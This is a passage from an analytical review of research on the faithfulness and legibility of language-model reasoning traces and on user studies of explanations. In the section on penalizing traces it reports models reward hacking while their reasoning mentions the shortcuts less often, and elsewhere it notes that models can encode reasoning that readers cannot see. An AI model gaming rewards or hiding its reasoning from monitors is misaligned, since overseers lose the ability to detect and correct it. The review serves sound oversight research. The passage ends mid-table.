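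The example covers only one small model and one sum, and it is evidence about post-hoc explanations more than about traces. It proves that a model's fluent and mathematically valid account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, but not how often that happens.

In another case from the same research, the model wrote its trace before the answer. The researchers gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace worked through several steps, stated that a cosine equalled 0.8, and arrived at 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the internal analysis showed that the model had started from the hinted 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would lead there. This is worse than leaving out a hint, because a reader who follows the steps sees a calculation that seems to support the answer, when the model actually worked backward from it.

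Introspection here means that what a model writes about its own processing depends on that processing. Some evidence points to a more limited kind of self-knowledge. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Such predictions could be useful to a user, but they don't require access to how the model computes its answer, just as a student can know that she is bad at organic chemistry without knowing why she gets a particular question wrong.

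Cornish and Rogers, whose result Young also reports, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. Its traces acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This makes a general ability to report influences seem doubtful, because a model that could observe what influenced its answers ought to report both kinds. The model may mention a harmful hint because it conflicts with the rest of the working, and leave out a helpful one because it fits. If so, users would mainly learn about the influences that conflicted with the rest of the working.

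### Writing on after the answer is settled

A trace reads as if the model reached its answer step by step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether this is so on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step in a trace, they converted the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token, as though the model were about to write. If the correct answer had a probability above 30%, they counted the model as committed to it. They checked whether the text had stated the answer by that point.

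The two matched on only 61.9% of steps. The type of problem made more difference than the model. They matched on 91% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B in a test of explicit logical deduction, but on 4% for Qwen2.5-32B in a planning test. In one planning example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had committed to its answer by the first step but continued writing.

Li and colleagues classify 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the text continues while the internal reading barely changes. They also report that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is less informative than it sounds because they had selected the steps for their lack of change. A separate test provides better evidence. When they replaced the text of such steps with other text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Much of what looked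 like deliberation therefore made no difference to the result.

This may be a check rather than a pretence. People also go over a sum again after they have the total, and a second look that confirms the first has some value. Another limitation matters more for users: the measure tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model settles early on a wrong answer and then argues for it at length.

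### Penalizing what the trace reveals

Companies could try to make traces more faithful, or at least more presentable, by scoring them during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did something similar by accident. In training, a model sometimes gets a high score through a shortcut instead of by doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google penalized such shortcuts, and in one run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

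Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by its traces would have mistakenly seen a great improvement.

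Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the traces into account. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the decline. The run was small and no released model came from it. Even at the end, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts left some sign in the trace, so the text was less informative but still useful. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

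Most people would prefer a reasoning trace without embarrassing admissions. But if a company trains its model to produce such traces, the model could misbehave as much as before while its traces reveal it less often. Readers therefore can't tell from a clean trace alone whether the model misbehaved.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace alone doesn't explain an answer and that anyone who uses it as an explanation should test it first. They think their own field is careless about this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that traces show the model's actual reasoning. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

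They attribute the mismatch to the model doing many things in parallel, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. To find the square root of 144, a model may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run something like a root calculation, and match the question to similar ones from training. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from such a trace, and the model still answered 12. The answer didn't depend on that step, even though it was true and a person would have needed it.

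Sometimes the reader can see that the displayed reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe traces that calculate a triangle's third side as 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides, with no mention of the change. The final answer is right even though the written steps are wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues found traces on very hard competition problems that made nonsensical leaps and still reached the correct solution. A careful reader who judged these answers by the written steps would reject them.

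In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that researchers have mistaken incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. Any account in words has to leave things out, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest is false. In their first experiment, they replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots and let the model answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced the original answer. In many settings more than 20% of the failed traces passed this second test, and in one setting with a larger model 72% did.

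They also measured how much of a hint's effect travels through a trace that never mentions it. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace that results. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

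Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint but keeping the trace written without it raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but keeping the trace written with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models in the main experiment, so the traces helped produce the answer and didn't just justify a decision already made.

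That result answers the charge that the trace plays no causal role, but not the charge that it is incomplete. A trace of this kind argues for option D because a professor's opinion tilted it towards D, but it never mentions the professor. The omission matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe the answer, because they will take the trace for independent support and may count the professor and the model as two sources when there is only one. Barez and colleagues make completeness one of their conditions for faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava don't, so the two sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a trace is faithful.

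The third argument in the reply is that models disclose more when they get more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. If $n$ responses switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint (here $c$ is a count), the estimate for one question is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

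For one small model with the professor hint, this came close to 90% at $k = 16$. The figure can be that high even when few traces mention the hint. If 40 responses switched and only 4 of them mentioned the hint, a single trace has a 10% chance of disclosing it, but the formula gives an 88% chance that at least one of sixteen will. The estimate can never fall as $k$ grows, and it rises whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't, so the rise is weak evidence for Zaman and Srivastava's view that the models were leaving out something they could have included. Their results for the small models with a metadata tag or a visual marker as the hint are more informative. The estimate hardly rose there, so some influences seem to stay out of the text however many traces are sampled.

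Repeated sampling could help an investigator, who can generate sixteen traces and read them all, but a user normally has only one. The automated judge in this study was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. The first set of results still held when only traces with no hint words were counted.

### When the model needs to write things down

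Displayed reasoning deserves more trust on hard problems. If a model can't reach an answer without writing intermediate steps, then information that the answer depends on must pass through the text. Barez and colleagues write that displayed reasoning may be more faithful on challenging tasks because it is part of the computation. They treat this as an open problem, since nobody has established which tasks qualify or whether anyone could predict if a given question does. Adding 36 and 59 clearly doesn't qualify, because the model can do it internally without writing any steps.

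*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) provides some evidence that traces carry usable content. Pal, Bau and Singh removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's trace and gave the trace to other models in place of their own reasoning. The problems required calculating clinical values from patient notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time without a trace and up to 66% of the time with a shared one, so the traces can't have contained only private shorthand.

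The agreement included wrong answers, however. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the problems right with no trace and 24% with a trace from a much smaller model. The models' own traces made little difference on these problems, raising average accuracy only from 29% to 32%. Pal and colleagues therefore show that traces can steer a model toward right or wrong answers, but not that the model needed them.

A result from Li and colleagues complicates the argument from difficulty. In their data, the text tended to match the model's internal commitment least in the settings where written reasoning improved accuracy most. Both findings can be true, because a model may need its early steps to reach an answer and then write many more that it doesn't need. The trace as a whole would then help the model reach the answer but mislead readers about when it did.

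The text can also contain information that a person can't read. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. Even if the model needed the trace to reach its answer, a reader can't tell from it which steps mattered.

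## Whether readers follow reasoning text correctly

Even when a model depends on its reasoning trace, a reader has to work out which sentences influenced which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this. They deleted sentences from a trace to measure how its sentences influenced one another, then asked readers to identify those connections.

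### Deleting one sentence at a time

The method starts with a finished trace, split into sentences. Suppose the researchers want to know whether the model used sentence $s_c$ when it wrote a later sentence $s_t$. They give the model the question and everything that came before $s_t$, leave out $s_c$, and let the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence means something different, they count $s_t$ as dependent on $s_c$. In symbols,

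$$s_t \text{ depends on } s_c \quad \text{exactly when} \quad M(q, T_{-c}) \not\approx M(q, T), \qquad c < t-1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $T$ is everything in the trace before $s_t$, $T_{-c}$ is the same text without $s_c$, $M(\ldots)$ is the next sentence the model writes, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The condition $c < t-1$ excludes the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would just write that sentence again if it were removed.

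Another language model rated, on a ten-point scale, how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers treated a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. They set the reasoning model to choose the most probable token every time, so that a sentence wouldn't change just because the model sampled different words.

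One of the paper's examples is a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers choose among four earlier sentences:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60-metre distance
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about first understanding the components

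The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Deleting C makes the model start its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B causes no such change, probably because the model can still read the distance in the question, which stays in the input.

### How readers did

Levy and colleagues had two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. From the 30 traces they built 50 questions like the one about James, each with one influential sentence and three with no influence. They recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and paid bonuses for high scores. The instructions explained the deletion rule, and every question included a hint that showed how the target sentence would begin if the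 influential sentence were missing.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Readers agreed with each other far too often to have been guessing, even though their average score was close to 25%. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers picked the same option. They also scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Readers evidently shared an idea of how the sentences connected, and on Qwen-3's traces it tended to lead them away from the right option.

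Pooling readers' answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions with high agreement, the most popular answer was right 42% of the time according to the abstract, but 40% according to the results section. The 40% figure must be correct, because 42% of 25 would be ten and a half questions. Someone guessing on all 25 would get ten or more right about 7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the group did better than chance, and much stronger evidence that readers can agree on a wrong answer.

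Education and experience made no detectable difference. People with a bachelor's degree scored 28% and those with a master's 29%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, against 30% for the others. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning text did no better than the 12 who didn't, and neither frequent use of AI nor time spent on a question predicted success. Levy and colleagues go too far in concluding that the failure is universal and that expertise would not help. Nearly everyone scored close to chance, so the test can't show much about who would do better on an easier one, and the study included nobody without a degree.

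### What counts as a connection

The test supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, because deleting a sentence tests only one sense in which a model "used" it. In another of the published questions, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, Seattle has 20, and the target sentence gives Charleston's total as 4 times 20. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep, but the answer scored as correct was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

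The calculation needs both facts. The trace repeats the fact about Charleston just before the target, so the model still has it when its first appearance is deleted. A participant who picked that first sentence had correctly identified a premise of the argument. If a trace contains the same fact twice, the model can produce the same output with either copy deleted, and the deletion rule then counts neither as used.

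Other questions are much harder for readers. In a problem about buying 16 glasses at two prices, the trace reaches the correct total of $64 and then continues with a self-check, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought the self-check depended on the calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the trace's first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model states the total without checking it. Perhaps the opening sets a hesitant tone that makes later self-checks more likely. Readers could not have inferred this dependence from the reasoning about the glasses, and the total is the same with or without the self-check.

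These examples support Levy and colleagues' main claim that models use text in ways readers don't expect, but they don't show that readers misunderstood the arithmetic. In their follow-up paper, *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues accept a similar point, writing that people can sometimes read a trace as a series of steps leading logically to the answer, even though it isn't a faithful explanation of the computation.

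Deterministic decoding also affects what counts as a connection. Suppose the model is 51% likely to continue with a calculation and 49% likely to continue with a plan. A deletion that shifts these chances by two points changes the model's continuation, so the test records a dependence. If a different deletion lowers the chance of the calculation from 95% to 55%, the effect is far larger, but the test records nothing because the calculation is still the most probable continuation. Chatbots usually sample their words, so a measure based on probabilities would describe their everyday behaviour better.

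The use of easy problems may also have affected the result. Both models solved all 15 and may not have needed most of what they wrote. On harder problems, where later steps rely more on written intermediate results, the logical and causal connections might match more often and readers might score higher. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other domains but haven't tested this.

### Another way to measure whether a step mattered

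Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that avoids the problem with deterministic decoding. They stop a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's "advantage":

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In one geometry problem, two remarks in a model's reasoning look equally important on the page but had different effects on the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far. The first, that the model might have misread the set-up, left the chance unchanged. The second, a similar remark 85 steps later about the coordinates of a point, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

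A step can have zero advantage and still be essential to the argument. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The model has to work out each part of the expression correctly, but no single step changes its chance of success, which is already close to 100%. So "this step mattered" can mean that the argument needs it, that deleting it changes the next sentence, or that it changed the odds of the final answer. A step can matter in any one of these senses without mattering in the others.

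Du and colleagues had language models, not people, try to identify the important steps in a reasoning trace from its text. Only about 2% of steps in the main test were important. Models without special training did better than chance but scored far below the highest score the measurement allowed. Training helped considerably when the trace ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. If a model trained for this task can't find the important steps in a trace that ends in a right answer, a casual reader probably can't either.

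Wrong answers may be easier for people as well. *GPO* (2025), a paper about training methods, used a small test with 50 college students to check its method of finding critical steps, which resembles Du and colleagues' measure. The students saw five problems, each with the correct answer and a trace that had gone wrong, and chose the step most critical to the failure from four options. They agreed with the method 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56% of the time, respectively.

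The 88% came from a problem about how many objects someone has, including four cars. In the trace, the cars add four to the total, but the next object is number five, as if there had been only two cars. The 76% came from a problem about a 12-hour trip with a rest stop every two hours. The trace gives six stops as the total. There are only five, because the sixth would fall on arrival, and a reader has to understand the argument to find this error.

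The scores are probably too high, because there were only five problems and the wrong options were picked at random. The students also knew that the answer was wrong and what the right answer was, which ordinary users don't. Even so, their results make it hard to treat the 29% as proof that people can't follow reasoning text. People seem to be able to follow the argument and find a flaw when they know there is one, but to have little idea which sentences influenced the model's answer.

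### Ease of reading

Real traces are often much longer than those in Levy and colleagues' test. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who examined long traces said they felt overloaded. They lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or jumped to a new point. Several fell back on web searches or their own knowledge to check a step.

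Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the reasoning text that helps models most is also the text people find clearest. They trained four small models on questions about overlapping events, using four kinds of reasoning text: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, short summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations based on them, and correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the program-assembled traces did worse than both summaries and explanations.

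Four groups of 25 people then rated one kind of text each, though the paper gives the total number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another. Higher scores are better in the first three rows of the table and worse in the last two.

| Rating | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
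| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues call these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages. Either way, readers liked the raw traces least and found them by far the most demanding. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and should write separate explanations for users.

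The first half of that advice doesn't follow from the ratings, because a text can be unpleasant to read and still contain the one assumption a user needs to see. The study also measured how useful the traces were for training other models, which is different from how much DeepSeek-R1 relied on them when it answered. It asked participants whether they had understood the reasoning but didn't test whether they had. As with Caire and colleagues' diagram symbols, opinions about clarity may be a poor guide to understanding, and a summary that scores 4.54 for being easy to follow may still give readers the wrong idea of how the model behaves.

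### Predicting the model's next answer

One way to test whether readers correctly understand a model's explanation is to ask them to predict its answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

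When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who took this explanation seriously would expect the same answer about pork belly. GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and its facts were sound, but it didn't describe a rule the model applied.

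Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

$C^*$ is the set of follow-up questions to which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer a reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation implies answers to ten follow-up questions and the model's actual answers match eight of them, its precision is 80%. Precision excludes questions that the explanation doesn't bear on, so a very narrow explanation can score well. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, meaning how varied the questions in $C^*$ are.

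This tests semantic transparency directly because readers must work out what the disclosure implies, predict how the model will behave, and find out whether they were right. Their reading of a word like "probably" can't be checked this way. Clarity ratings don't provide such a test, and neither does Levy and colleagues' method, which concerns the effect of a deletion that no user would make. The test covers only part of the definition, though, because a reader who correctly predicts what the model will say about pork belly still doesn't know whether it is true.

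When people made the predictions, on yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than explanations written after it. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation (a correlation of about 0.02 or less). Noise in the ratings can't account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4. Training a model to give explanations people approve of could therefore make the explanations more convincing without helping people predict the model's behaviour more accurately.

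### What the explanation adds

A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. Readers might predict a model just as well by assuming that it knows what they know. Later studies therefore have each person or model predict twice. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026),

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\mathrm{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

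The predictor $P$ makes two predictions, both using the original question $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the follow-up question $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$. Only the second also uses the explanation $e$, so any improvement should come from the explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4 helped 28 volunteers predict its behavior. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

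The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. Some predicted correctly because the explanation gave a criterion that applied to the follow-up question, for example that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. Others abandoned a correct first guess. One of them took an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations also helped little when the follow-up question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned.

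Results look better when language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other models predicted the answers. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

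An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The 18 models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The same formula gives only about 5% for Hong and Roth's volunteers. The two studies used different questions and models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Hong and Roth also tested language models as predictors, and these gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. On the items that people had judged, the models' yes-or-no predictions agreed with the human ones only about 60% of the time. A good score from a simulated reader is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

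Mayne and colleagues also found bad failures that don't show up in averages. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

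Much of the evidence comes from tidy cases in which a few listed details vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. It had been misled by the names of the two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts. The researchers then trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of similar changes. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

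Training might eventually produce explanations that predict behaviour better. Hase and Potts propose a method for this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Karvonen and colleagues report that the method brought a gain of 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Most chatbot requests call for more than a yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) extends the test to longer outputs. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can rule out many possible summaries of the next article but can't list all the ones that remain. This makes it hard to judge whether the reader predicted the output correctly, so researchers know less about what people learn from explanations in everyday use.

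## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people spot wrong answers

A chatbot user has to judge an answer without knowing whether it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) put 308 American adults in this position. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. They had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, and participants were not told which during the task. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

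The explanations were short paragraphs of facts supporting Theta's answer. They did not describe how Theta had found the answer, so they resembled post-hoc explanations more than reasoning traces. The last column of the table is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| Participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
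|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more likely than its right ones.

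Explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known earlier study, in which Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations led people to accept more incorrect AI recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. That study used older, more specialized systems, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the problem also occurs with fluent text from a language model.

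Greater reliance can still improve decisions on average. If a share $a$ of a chatbot's answers is right, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by $\Delta_R$ and of wrong answers by $\Delta_W$, the share of appropriate decisions changes by

$$\Delta = a\,\Delta_R - (1-a)\,\Delta_W$$

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta was right half the time ($a = 0.5$). Explanations raised people's acceptance of its right answers by 11.0 points ($\Delta_R$) and of its wrong answers by 4.6 points ($\Delta_W$), so overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, overall accuracy would have risen by 9.4 points, even though people would still have accepted more of its wrong answers. The effect of explanations on overall accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the model is right, and researchers have to examine the wrong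 answers separately to find out whether explanations help people spot errors.

### Contradictions and gaps

Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction in this experiment always meant that the answer was wrong.

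The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which arose in only three questions. Those questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected agreement. The 69.7% agreement that remained matters more than the size of the drop. The explanations were under 180 words long, and participants could have found the contradictions without special knowledge, but most still gave an answer that the explanation disproved.

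Omissions seem to be harder to notice than contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on reasoning chains with deliberate flaws, and counted the trials in which a reader missed the error and gave a high rating for trust or agreement. This happened in 27.5% of trials with an omission, 14.5% of those with a contradiction and 13.0% of those with invented content. Readers may have supplied the missing premise themselves, as people do in conversation. Summaries of reasoning traces can easily have such omissions.

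Readers in that study also tended to trust reasoning when they agreed with its verdict, and those with higher agreement and trust detected fewer errors. Accepting a conclusion may give readers less reason to look for mistakes, though missing a mistake could also leave them with less reason to reject the conclusion.

Asking a chatbot for more explanation doesn't reliably help people spot wrong answers. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons why the answer might be wrong. Participants changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 repeated tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Follow-up questions worked better when a participant had noticed something specific. One person saw ChatGPT give 2008 and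 then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, checked the individual facts in three more rounds, and got the right answer.

### Full traces and summaries

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested displays closer to those in current reasoning products. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one problem, participants had to choose which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary with the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

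The two right-hand columns show discrimination and Brier scores for participants' confidence in their own answers, using the measures from the first section. Higher discrimination and lower Brier scores are better.

| Group | Solved | Estimated | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only (187 people) | 6.18 | 7.92 | 6.5 points | 0.289 |
| Full trace (183 people) | 5.46 | 7.91 | 4.7 points | 0.342 |
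| Summary (189 people) | 6.11 | 8.07 | 6.2 points | 0.296 |

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The researchers had promised a small bonus to people whose estimate matched their score, so participants had a reason to estimate accurately. The groups' differences in discrimination are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would have had a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any group's average.

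The model answered five of the ten problems correctly, so a person who copied all its answers would have scored 5. If participants kept all the right answers, they corrected about 1.2 of the five wrong ones when shown the answer alone, 1.1 with a summary and 0.5 with a full trace. They probably rejected some right answers too, in which case they corrected more wrong ones than this.

The full-trace group differed from the others in two more ways, either of which could help explain why it was worse at catching errors. Its traces and answers came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, while the other groups used GPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which both models got the same score, but one model's reasoning could still be clearer or more misleading than the other's. The full-trace group also had to click a button to see the final answer, and could go on without clicking.

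Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, because it let people form their own view first, and that full traces may therefore do more harm than they measured. That may be right, but a person who reads a long trace and never opens the answer could also misjudge what the reasoning concluded. The experiment can't separate the effect of the trace from the effects of the model and the button.

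The comparison between summaries and answers alone is much easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to click. It is also more relevant to the big commercial chatbots, which show summaries. Seeing a summary barely changed how many problems people solved or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, it raised their trust in the system from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and they found the experience more interesting and enjoyable. Users may therefore prefer a product that shows summaries even if the summaries don't help them judge its answers.

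People may also report trusting misleading explanations as much as honest ones. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations that accompanied news headlines written by a model. Explanations raised trust when participants could compare several responses, and the effect depended on whether the explanations were faithful. When participants saw one response at a time, as chatbot users normally do, the gains disappeared and they trusted all the responses about equally, including deceptive ones.

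### Arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge answers they can't check. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong.

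Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation arguing for the answer, or one arguing both for and against it.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that participants accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted, $R$, and the share of wrong answers rejected, $1-W$. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore

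$$W = 1 + R - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

For instance, with the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. Palod and colleagues also report $W$ directly in another table, with slightly different figures.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
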